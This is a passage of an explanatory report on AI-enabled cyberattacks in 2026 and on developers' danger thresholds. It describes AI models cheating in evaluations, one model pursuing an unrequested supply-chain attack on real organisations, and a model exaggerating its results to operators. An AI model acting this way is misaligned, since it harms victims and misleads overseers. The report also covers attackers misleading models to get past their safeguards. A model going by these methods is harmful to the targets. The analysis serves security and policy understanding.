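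Real and serious flaws create the most work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes and the system behind them, and few open-source projects have nearly that many contributors. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The company sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

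An attacker with the same list of findings can discard the false and trivial ones and needs only a few that work, while the maintainers have to examine every report and fix every real flaw. Attackers therefore have the advantage as long as models find flaws faster than people can fix them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, as they did from fuzzers, because developers can use the same models to catch flaws before releasing their software.

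### Can smaller models do the same?

The strongest challenge to the claims about Mythos Preview comes from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, showed Anthropic's best-known examples to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which was much harder. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented results like these as a refutation of Anthropic's claims.

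However, Fort had picked out the relevant code and explained how the program used it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum post about the dispute, objects that the models also received hints. Fort himself says the test does not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws unaided.

Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is easier than finding it in a whole project, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions (small units of code), one of which is flawed, and a model always recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. The model would get a perfect score if it saw only the flawed function, but on the whole project it would raise about 500 false alarms along with the one correct warning. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, which a person could check in a day or two.

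After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed six models the FreeBSD code before and after the flaw was fixed, three times each. All six recognised the flaw every time, but only one accepted the repaired version every time, and three never accepted it. Larger models make this kind of mistake too. In another of Fort's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5.4 models flagged a short piece of code that looked dangerous but was safe.

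Selecting a passage for a model also removes much of the reasoning needed to find a flaw. Some of the Firefox flaws depended on how distant parts of the browser interact, so someone who picked out the right parts would already have done much of that reasoning. Anthropic also narrowed the search by giving each copy of Mythos Preview a single file to focus on, but the model had ranked the files itself and could run the program to test suspected flaws.

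In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the criticism with a better experiment. A simple scanner used OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano to examine the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without being told where to look. The model described each file, looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings. Hundreds of findings remained, and the researchers used AI coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Some were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed several findings. The model costs for this scan and all the related tests were under $100.

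This is good evidence that cheap models can find unknown flaws in a large project. But people and other AI tools made the final selection, and FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious the most important finding was. The scanner was designed for memory errors, and Fort says it would probably miss many complex logic flaws.

Results with small models can also vary from run to run. In Fort's test on the file that had contained the original FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4-nano found the flaw in two of three attempts. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* repeated the experiment with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw, but a rerun cast doubt on that result. If a model has a two-thirds chance of finding a flaw each time, three independent runs have a 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%, chance of finding it at least once. Repeated runs cost little with a small model, but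 they also produce more false alarms to sort through.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) argues, like Fort, that the system around a model matters more than the model. It describes a workflow that reproduced such findings with commercially available models. Mozilla's experience partly supports this view, since its new system was effective before Mythos Preview arrived. The argument is weaker for exploits, where Fort acknowledges that Mythos Preview stands out. He tested whether smaller models could reason about an exploit, not whether they could build a working one. Withholding the model therefore did little to stop attackers from finding flaws with AI, but it probably delayed them in exploiting the harder ones. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models this capable would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

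### A reporter finds his first vulnerability

Even a beginner can now find a real flaw with free models. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he did it for the security news site CyberScoop in November 2026. One of his two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, suggested looking for popular but complex software that experts had examined less closely than Linux. He chose a WordPress plugin, an add-on for websites, with more than 40,000 active installations.

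Otto searched the code for terms he didn't understand and relied on the models to explain them. After six hours, he had found, tested and reported a flaw that could let an attacker trick an administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours.

The case shows that someone who cannot code can find a real vulnerability with free models, without Mythos Preview. The model also advised him on where to look, a kind of help that code-scanning tests leave out.

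Otto's article does not show how often a beginner would succeed. If 50 reporters had tried this and 49 had found nothing, we would probably have read only his article. He also covers security for a living, so he knew roughly how people find and report flaws, even though he couldn't read the code. WordPress plugins are also a favourable target, as they contain more than 90% of known WordPress vulnerabilities.

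The case also has no baseline. Nobody tested whether Otto could have found anything in six hours with a search engine and an ordinary scanner. If he couldn't have, this would be a clear example of skill uplift. As far as the article shows, he also didn't learn to find flaws by himself. A trial could settle whether models give beginners this uplift by giving several hundred of them the same set of plugins and six hours each, but giving only half of the beginners a model. The organisers would have to include some plugins with no known flaws, to see how many false reports each group sends to the maintainers.

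## From known flaws to complete attacks

Finding a flaw is only one part of breaking into an organisation. An attacker can skip that step by using a stolen password or a known flaw that the victim has not fixed, but must still find something worth taking once inside. Language models now help with nearly every stage of an attack, and in some recorded cases they carried out most of it.

### The stages of an intrusion

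| Stage | What the attacker does | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Studying targets | Maps an organisation's computers and staff | Examines many organisations at once |
| Getting in | Uses a stolen password, a deceptive message or a software flaw | Tests passwords, writes messages, builds exploits |
| Spreading | Collects more passwords and moves to other computers | Works out how an unfamiliar network fits together |
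| Staying | Keeps access after the victim starts looking | Rebuilds malicious programs that security software has recognised |
| Taking data | Copies out valuable information | Sorts through far more than a person could read |
| Profiting | Sells the data, demands a ransom or uses it for spying | Less so far, as people still make most of the decisions |

A person using a chatbot has to carry each answer to the next stage of an attack. An *agent* is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next step by itself. Attackers now run groups of agents under a coordinating program. Several of these programs are free to download because their makers meant them for security testers, who break into a client's network with permission.

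### How a fix gives away a flaw

When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone with both versions of the program can compare them, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. Suppose the new version checks that visitors have logged in before it displays a customer list. The old version evidently showed the list to anyone, and it still does wherever people haven't installed the update.

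This comparison used to take expert knowledge and time, as Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) points out, and models can now automate much of it. They do it well, according to Google's explanation in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, because the attacker has only a small set of material to study, such as the code versions, the release notes and published research on the flaw. A search for an unknown flaw has to cover much more.

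To see why the time saved matters, suppose 10,000 organisations use a program and, each week, half of those still without the fix install it.

- If the attacker needs 28 days to build an exploit, 10,000 × (½)⁴ = 625 organisations are still exposed.
- If he needs 4 days, 10,000 × (½)^(4/7) ≈ 6,730 are.
- If he needs 1 day, 10,000 × (½)^(1/7) ≈ 9,060 are.

An attacker who finishes an exploit in four days has almost eleven times as many possible victims as one who takes four weeks to finish the same exploit.

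In August 2026, users of PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, faced attacks through two flaws that together could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, researchers had used AI to make working exploits within a day. Mynavi News reports that four days after the flaws became public, an attacker was exploiting them on a large scale, and had apparently used a model to build the exploit and choose targets. The targets included hundreds of organisations. Nobody can say how long the same attacker would have taken without a model, and a skilled group might also have managed it in four days.

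Models also produce many exploits that don't work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after fixes were released in October for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. None worked, but security researchers had to check each one, because defenders can't ignore a published exploit until somebody has tested it. Attackers can simply discard the ones that fail.

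### A simulated company network

Researchers use simulations to measure how often a model can complete an attack, because attackers don't publish their failure rates. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between computers and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

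AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added newer results in May.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
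| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

AISI had first credited GPT-5.5 with two complete attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, gives better evidence. The April version never completed it and got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

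To complete a long attack, a model must be very reliable at every step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time (0.3^(1/32)). To finish 60% of the time, it would need about 98.4%. The real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of complete attacks.

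The simulation left out much of what would stop an attacker, including security staff watching the network, defensive software and any penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with the attacker already inside the network. Even a modest risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of catching and removing the attacker at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that otherwise succeeded 60% of the time would then succeed only about 12% of the time.

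AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. That may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs, because he can try a hundred weak networks and move on from the ones where he fails.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported results for open-weight models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the company network and then stalled. It got about as far overall as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Runs were cheap enough to repeat. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost only $1.19 but did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

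AISI has said it will add active defences to its simulations, but its listed posts, the latest from 26 October 2026, include no results from a defended network. AISI also warns that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may have come from methods the test designers didn't intend.

The list also includes an incident in which agents, during a routine cyber test, took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, had pursued a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for that attack, so the case is evidence of what a model may attempt unprompted, but it provides little evidence of how much the model helps a criminal.

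### The espionage campaign of 2025

The models in AISI's tests worked alone, whereas people have directed most of the real attacks that companies have described. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

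The operators entered a target and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. A coordinating program then gave tasks to several copies of the model. In one example, the model spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of the model's time and 5 to 20 minutes of human work. At the midpoints of these ranges, the model worked about 20 to 25 minutes for each minute a person worked, so one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once.

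Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work. It based this on the number and timing of requests and other patterns of activity, but did not explain how it calculated the percentage. There were thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed them. However, the number of requests is a poor measure of how much useful work the model did, since it may need hundreds for something an expert does in three. People also made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack, whether to break in and which data to keep.

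The model often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is less of an obstacle for passwords, which an attacker can test by trying them, than for stolen documents whose value the model has misjudged.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations could look for in their own records. It could see only what happened through Claude. The company benefits if its models seem powerful and its security team seems effective, though it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a time.

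The campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools. The group itself mostly built the software that connected those tools to the model. For a well-funded espionage group, this setup automated known steps on a scale that would otherwise have taken a large team.

### A zero-day in criminal hands

By May 2026 criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google was highly confident that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, mainly because of how the code was written. The model was neither Google's Gemini nor Mythos, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The exploit bypassed the second step of logging in, such as a code sent to a phone, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

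The flaw was a logic error. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the rule about the second step. Mythos Preview had found flaws of this kind during Anthropic's tests, and a criminal group had apparently found this one with the help of a different model.

The criminals planned to attack many organisations at once. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explains that extortion alerts victims to the break-in. Criminals therefore cannot use a zero-day quietly for long and do best to use it widely and fast. Google helped the maker of the tool close the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The case shows that criminals can obtain a zero-day with a model's help, but there are no known victims.

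Hultquist told reporters that there are probably many more such exploits. He may be right, but Google had documented only this one. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers most often use models as other people do, to look things up and solve technical problems. In one of its examples, APT45, a group associated with North Korea, went beyond such routine use. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

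### Small groups with many victims

Ten months after its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic published a broader collection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it includes technical traces for several groups. Four of them show the range:

| Who | Recorded scale | What the model did |
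|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran much of the operation and rebuilt malicious programs when security products detected them |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | About 200 organisations' data taken through one provider | Did nearly all the work of the theft |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock |
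| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 of them entered | Coordinated the search for weaknesses and helped build an exploit |

These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, sometimes through access stolen from paying customers. None of them used the Mythos models that Anthropic was restricting. Withholding the strongest model therefore did not prevent these attacks, though the attackers might have done more damage with it.

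In one case, attackers from the ShinyHunters gang went from a single stolen access token, a digital key that lets software log in, to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking criminal unconnected with the gang attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days after finding a method that had worked on one of them. He was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never succeeded.

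Anthropic says these campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. It defines uplift as the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. But it had no comparison group, so the claim rests on its investigators' judgment of what a person could have done alone. The investigators also chose the most notable cases, so we can't infer from the activist's one-in-three success rate how well a typical attacker does with Claude.

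Greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Someone who knows which database matters can do more damage than a hundred agents collecting worthless files. Autonomy mainly lowers the cost of each attempt. Anthropic expects this to make smaller targets worth attacking, as lower costs do in phishing.

### Exploits with nobody at the keyboard

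In early September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. The nearest case in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) was a campaign that an attacker planned, built and carried out in less than six hours with a coding chatbot. It collected thousands of passwords and other login details. AI agents managed the scanning and solved technical problems as they arose, but the attacker had set up the campaign.

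Google's next report, on 16 November, described a system called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security, Google found it on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It was connected to several models, some commercial and some running locally. It compared versions of popular web applications from before and after each fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement.

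"Without a person" applies only to those stages. A person had built the system, connected it to the models and apparently become interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in its settings described it as a pilot. The server also held stolen data, but the agents may not have stolen it, because the operator kept other attack tools there too, including scripts for guessing passwords. The published accounts don't include the number of exploits the system wrote or how many worked.

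The change since September may also be smaller than it looks. Google discovered the system because its operator was careless, and more careful attackers may have been running similar ones for months. But a single pilot doesn't show that the method is common or profitable.

Other attackers were using the freely available coordinating programs. Google found that these programs could exploit simple flaws and adjust to what they found, but "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. AISI's simulation could not measure this weakness. A system that makes thousands of easily detected attempts may do well in an unmonitored network but badly in one with alarms. Google expects such systems to become harder to detect as the models improve.

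### Whether this is only automation

Hultquist, quoted in Hindustan Times, summarised the November findings by saying that attackers mostly still target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion, that the attacks were familiar but their economics had changed. Google investigates break-ins at its clients, while Anthropic sees what people ask of Claude, so the two companies draw on different evidence and their agreement carries some weight. Both also sell AI for defence, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, but a company trying to do that would be unlikely to stress that the methods were ordinary.

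The conclusion is partly reassuring because known flaws have known fixes. An organisation that installs the fix in time is safe from that attack, whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. Strong login checks and good records of network activity help against AI agents as they do against people.

Defenders now have less time, though. A company that installs updates once a month could reasonably hope to do so before most attackers had an exploit. It can't count on that if exploits appear within a day, and installing every fix immediately is risky because an update may break something the business depends on. The company also has to respond faster to break-ins. If a three-hour intrusion begins at midnight, an analyst who reads the overnight alarms at nine in the morning sees them six hours after it ended. OKdiario mentions agents that Microsoft detected stealing data five minutes after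 someone had left a key exposed. Other attacks are slower, and the same article mentions some on schools in which agents took three to four days to take over a network.

Speed also makes security software a weaker defence. The software recognises a malicious program by its features, and an attacker used to need days or weeks to rebuild a program once defenders knew it. The Russian-speaking group's agents checked whether security products detected its programs and kept changing them until they went undetected. A new detection rule may therefore delay attackers by hours instead of weeks.

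Parallel attacks create a different problem because many organisations need help at once. A firm that investigates break-ins can send its staff to a few clients a week. If one attacker enters 14 organisations and another reaches 200 through a single provider, most victims will have to wait. Small organisations are in the worst position because they had relied on not being worth an expert attacker's time.

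For less skilled attackers, the help may go beyond automation. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, one of the free coordinating programs, which criminals had used since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduces the FBI's statement that the program lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. That would be skill uplift, though the FBI did not say how it had assessed the users' expertise. Anthropic's cases are ambiguous. The activist built a specialised scanning tool and a search engine for stolen personal data with the model's help, but we don't know what he could have built without it. Neither of the two undergraduates was a novice, since both were studying computing and one was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

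The best evidence against the "only automation" view is that attackers have used models to find previously unknown flaws. Besides the criminals' exploit from May, Anthropic describes two cases. The activist used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to make himself an administrator of at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also searched the software of network devices and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

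Installing updates does not protect anyone against previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, but finding one is not in itself a new capability. Human experts find them too, and these were of familiar types. The nearest thing to a new capability in the record is a small group running such searches day and night while also attacking dozens of organisations. A government with enough specialists could have done that before, but it is less clear whether two students and their colleagues could have. That depends partly on how many of the dozen possible flaws were real, which Anthropic does not say.

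## How developers and institutes decide that a danger threshold is crossed

A developer must choose a new model's safeguards before it knows what attackers will do with the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore publish *thresholds*, capability levels at which they say they will require stronger safeguards, and test their leading models against them. Government bodies such as AISI test some of the same models, but each developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

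### From a written threshold to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Models at either threshold need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

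In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence:

1. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance. A model crosses it by building working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also crosses it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.
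2. OpenAI tested Astra with the looser safeguards that approved security teams get, since refusals would have hidden some of its abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those published flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 that had become public between June and August. During this test, the model found and used two zero-days.
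3. Experts led further tests on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
4. OpenAI weighed all the evidence and declared the rating. Under its rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.
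5. OpenAI attached protections, including closer monitoring, more reliable refusals and limited access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

The threshold is about "many" systems, but the announcement describes complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also doesn't explain there how much the experts contributed. The rating therefore depends on the reasonable inference that a model with these abilities could succeed against other systems.

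OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. In 2025, the company had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause only in the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

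### Which thresholds name a baseline

The wording of a threshold determines what kind of test could show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the wording of the first, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the second. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way if nobody restricted it. The table paraphrases the main thresholds, using the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

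| Threshold | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating them, or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
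| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic weapons | Not named |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | The specialists' expertise |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN and cyber | Give attackers enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Implied by "uplift", but not named |

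Only OpenAI's High threshold for biology has a dated baseline, which is 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't call a model harmless just because it adds little to the previous one. But nobody can now run a trial against that baseline, because a control group in 2026 would search an internet with five more years of research papers and instructional videos. If these help novices, a trial will find less uplift than it would have found against the 2021 baseline. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, which describes a biology student better than a member of the public.

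The cyber thresholds mainly concern which tasks a model can perform, which is easier to test because it requires no control group. But automating an attack is a demanding standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate anything. The attacks of 2026 support this objection, since people directed several of the most serious break-ins.

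A developer can restrict a model without having a formal threshold for the capability that concerns it. In early 2026 Anthropic's policy had no such threshold for cyber capabilities, but the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber capabilities.

Developers can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it appears more demanding. A model might greatly speed up such a team's work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so a model that hasn't crossed the new threshold might have crossed the old one.

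### Precaution and proof

OpenAI can rate a model High without having shown that it is dangerous. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High in biology, while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Active Site trial, run that summer, did not settle that question either.

OpenAI then took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity, treating a model as High in that field for the first time in February 2026. In March, it extended the associated protections to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By July, it was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

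Precautionary ratings have become common because tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. Someone who can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't build one, but answering them all correctly doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, makes the same point about the company's evaluations. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Once a model passes every quick test, the developer has to either run a slow, expensive trial or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

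On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it said the model had them. Both statements led to restrictions, but the second is much stronger evidence about the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's verdicts on biology also mix the two standards. *CB Threat Models* lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It found the same for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed". This is a fair concern if a developer needs positive proof before it declares a threshold crossed. But the verdict matters less when protections don't depend on it. Anthropic attached protections to Mythos 5 for both kinds of weapon, and in 2025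 it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether they were necessary.

Anthropic concluded in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which experts worked with the model on problems involving rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

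These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but does not replace the best of them. But the time savings are estimates, and participants' opinions are no substitute for a control group. thezvi agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have changed it. This is the more serious problem, because a developer that sets no cutoff score beforehand can interpret almost any improvement as too small to cross the danger threshold.

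OpenAI's latest ratings have a different weakness, because they can't distinguish between models that have reached the top level, Critical. On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently published browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models have the same cybersecurity rating. Models rated Critical still have limits, as no model could break into a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

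Google's assessments of Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn of 2026, also could not rule out that the model had crossed various danger thresholds, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Why persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI listed persuasion among four tracked dangers in its first framework, published in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. The revised framework tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

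Persuasion does not fit some of these criteria well. Political opinions usually change slowly, most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, and the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. But being hard to measure is a poor reason to leave persuasion out. Researchers have compared models with human persuaders in thousands of conversations, which is more direct evidence than anyone has about novices and biological weapons.

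In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level to its AI safety framework for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations (quoted in iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). The level remains in the April 2026 version. A model does not reach it merely by outperforming canvassers in a chat, because the company's levels are about severe harm.

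OpenAI has since brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists this risk alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Unlike the other three, harmful manipulation has no levels. OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

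This argument is reasonable for political campaigns, because their effect depends on how many people they reach, which no test before release can measure. Monitoring is weaker against romance scams, because the conversations look like ordinary friendly talk. It also can't cover an open-weight model that someone runs on a laptop.

Ordinary fraud mostly falls outside these thresholds, whatever a company decides about persuasion. OpenAI's 2026 framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A million separate thefts of $1,000 would total $1 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold.

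### What users can reach

A threshold describes what a model can do, but most customers get a restricted version. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. So a test of one can give a misleading idea of what users of the other can get.

OpenAI similarly limits Astra's more advanced help with security work to approved users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned in November that anyone probing a bank's website could use a model about as capable as one OpenAI had restricted two weeks earlier. But OpenAI also tightened the default limits on the GPT-6.2 models, which Infobae reports are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to reserve the version with fewer refusals for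 a small, separately approved group, so an ordinary user may get less help from a more capable model.

Limiting access also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

Refusals reduce misuse but don't prevent it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten different attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, so the calculation mainly shows why a developer needs more than one layer of protection.

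An independent test found a gap in one of these layers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release with different safeguards removed. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that an early version without the external biology filters refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and the versions with full safeguards had done so throughout. The flaw would have mattered if someone had got past the filters or used an approved account without them.

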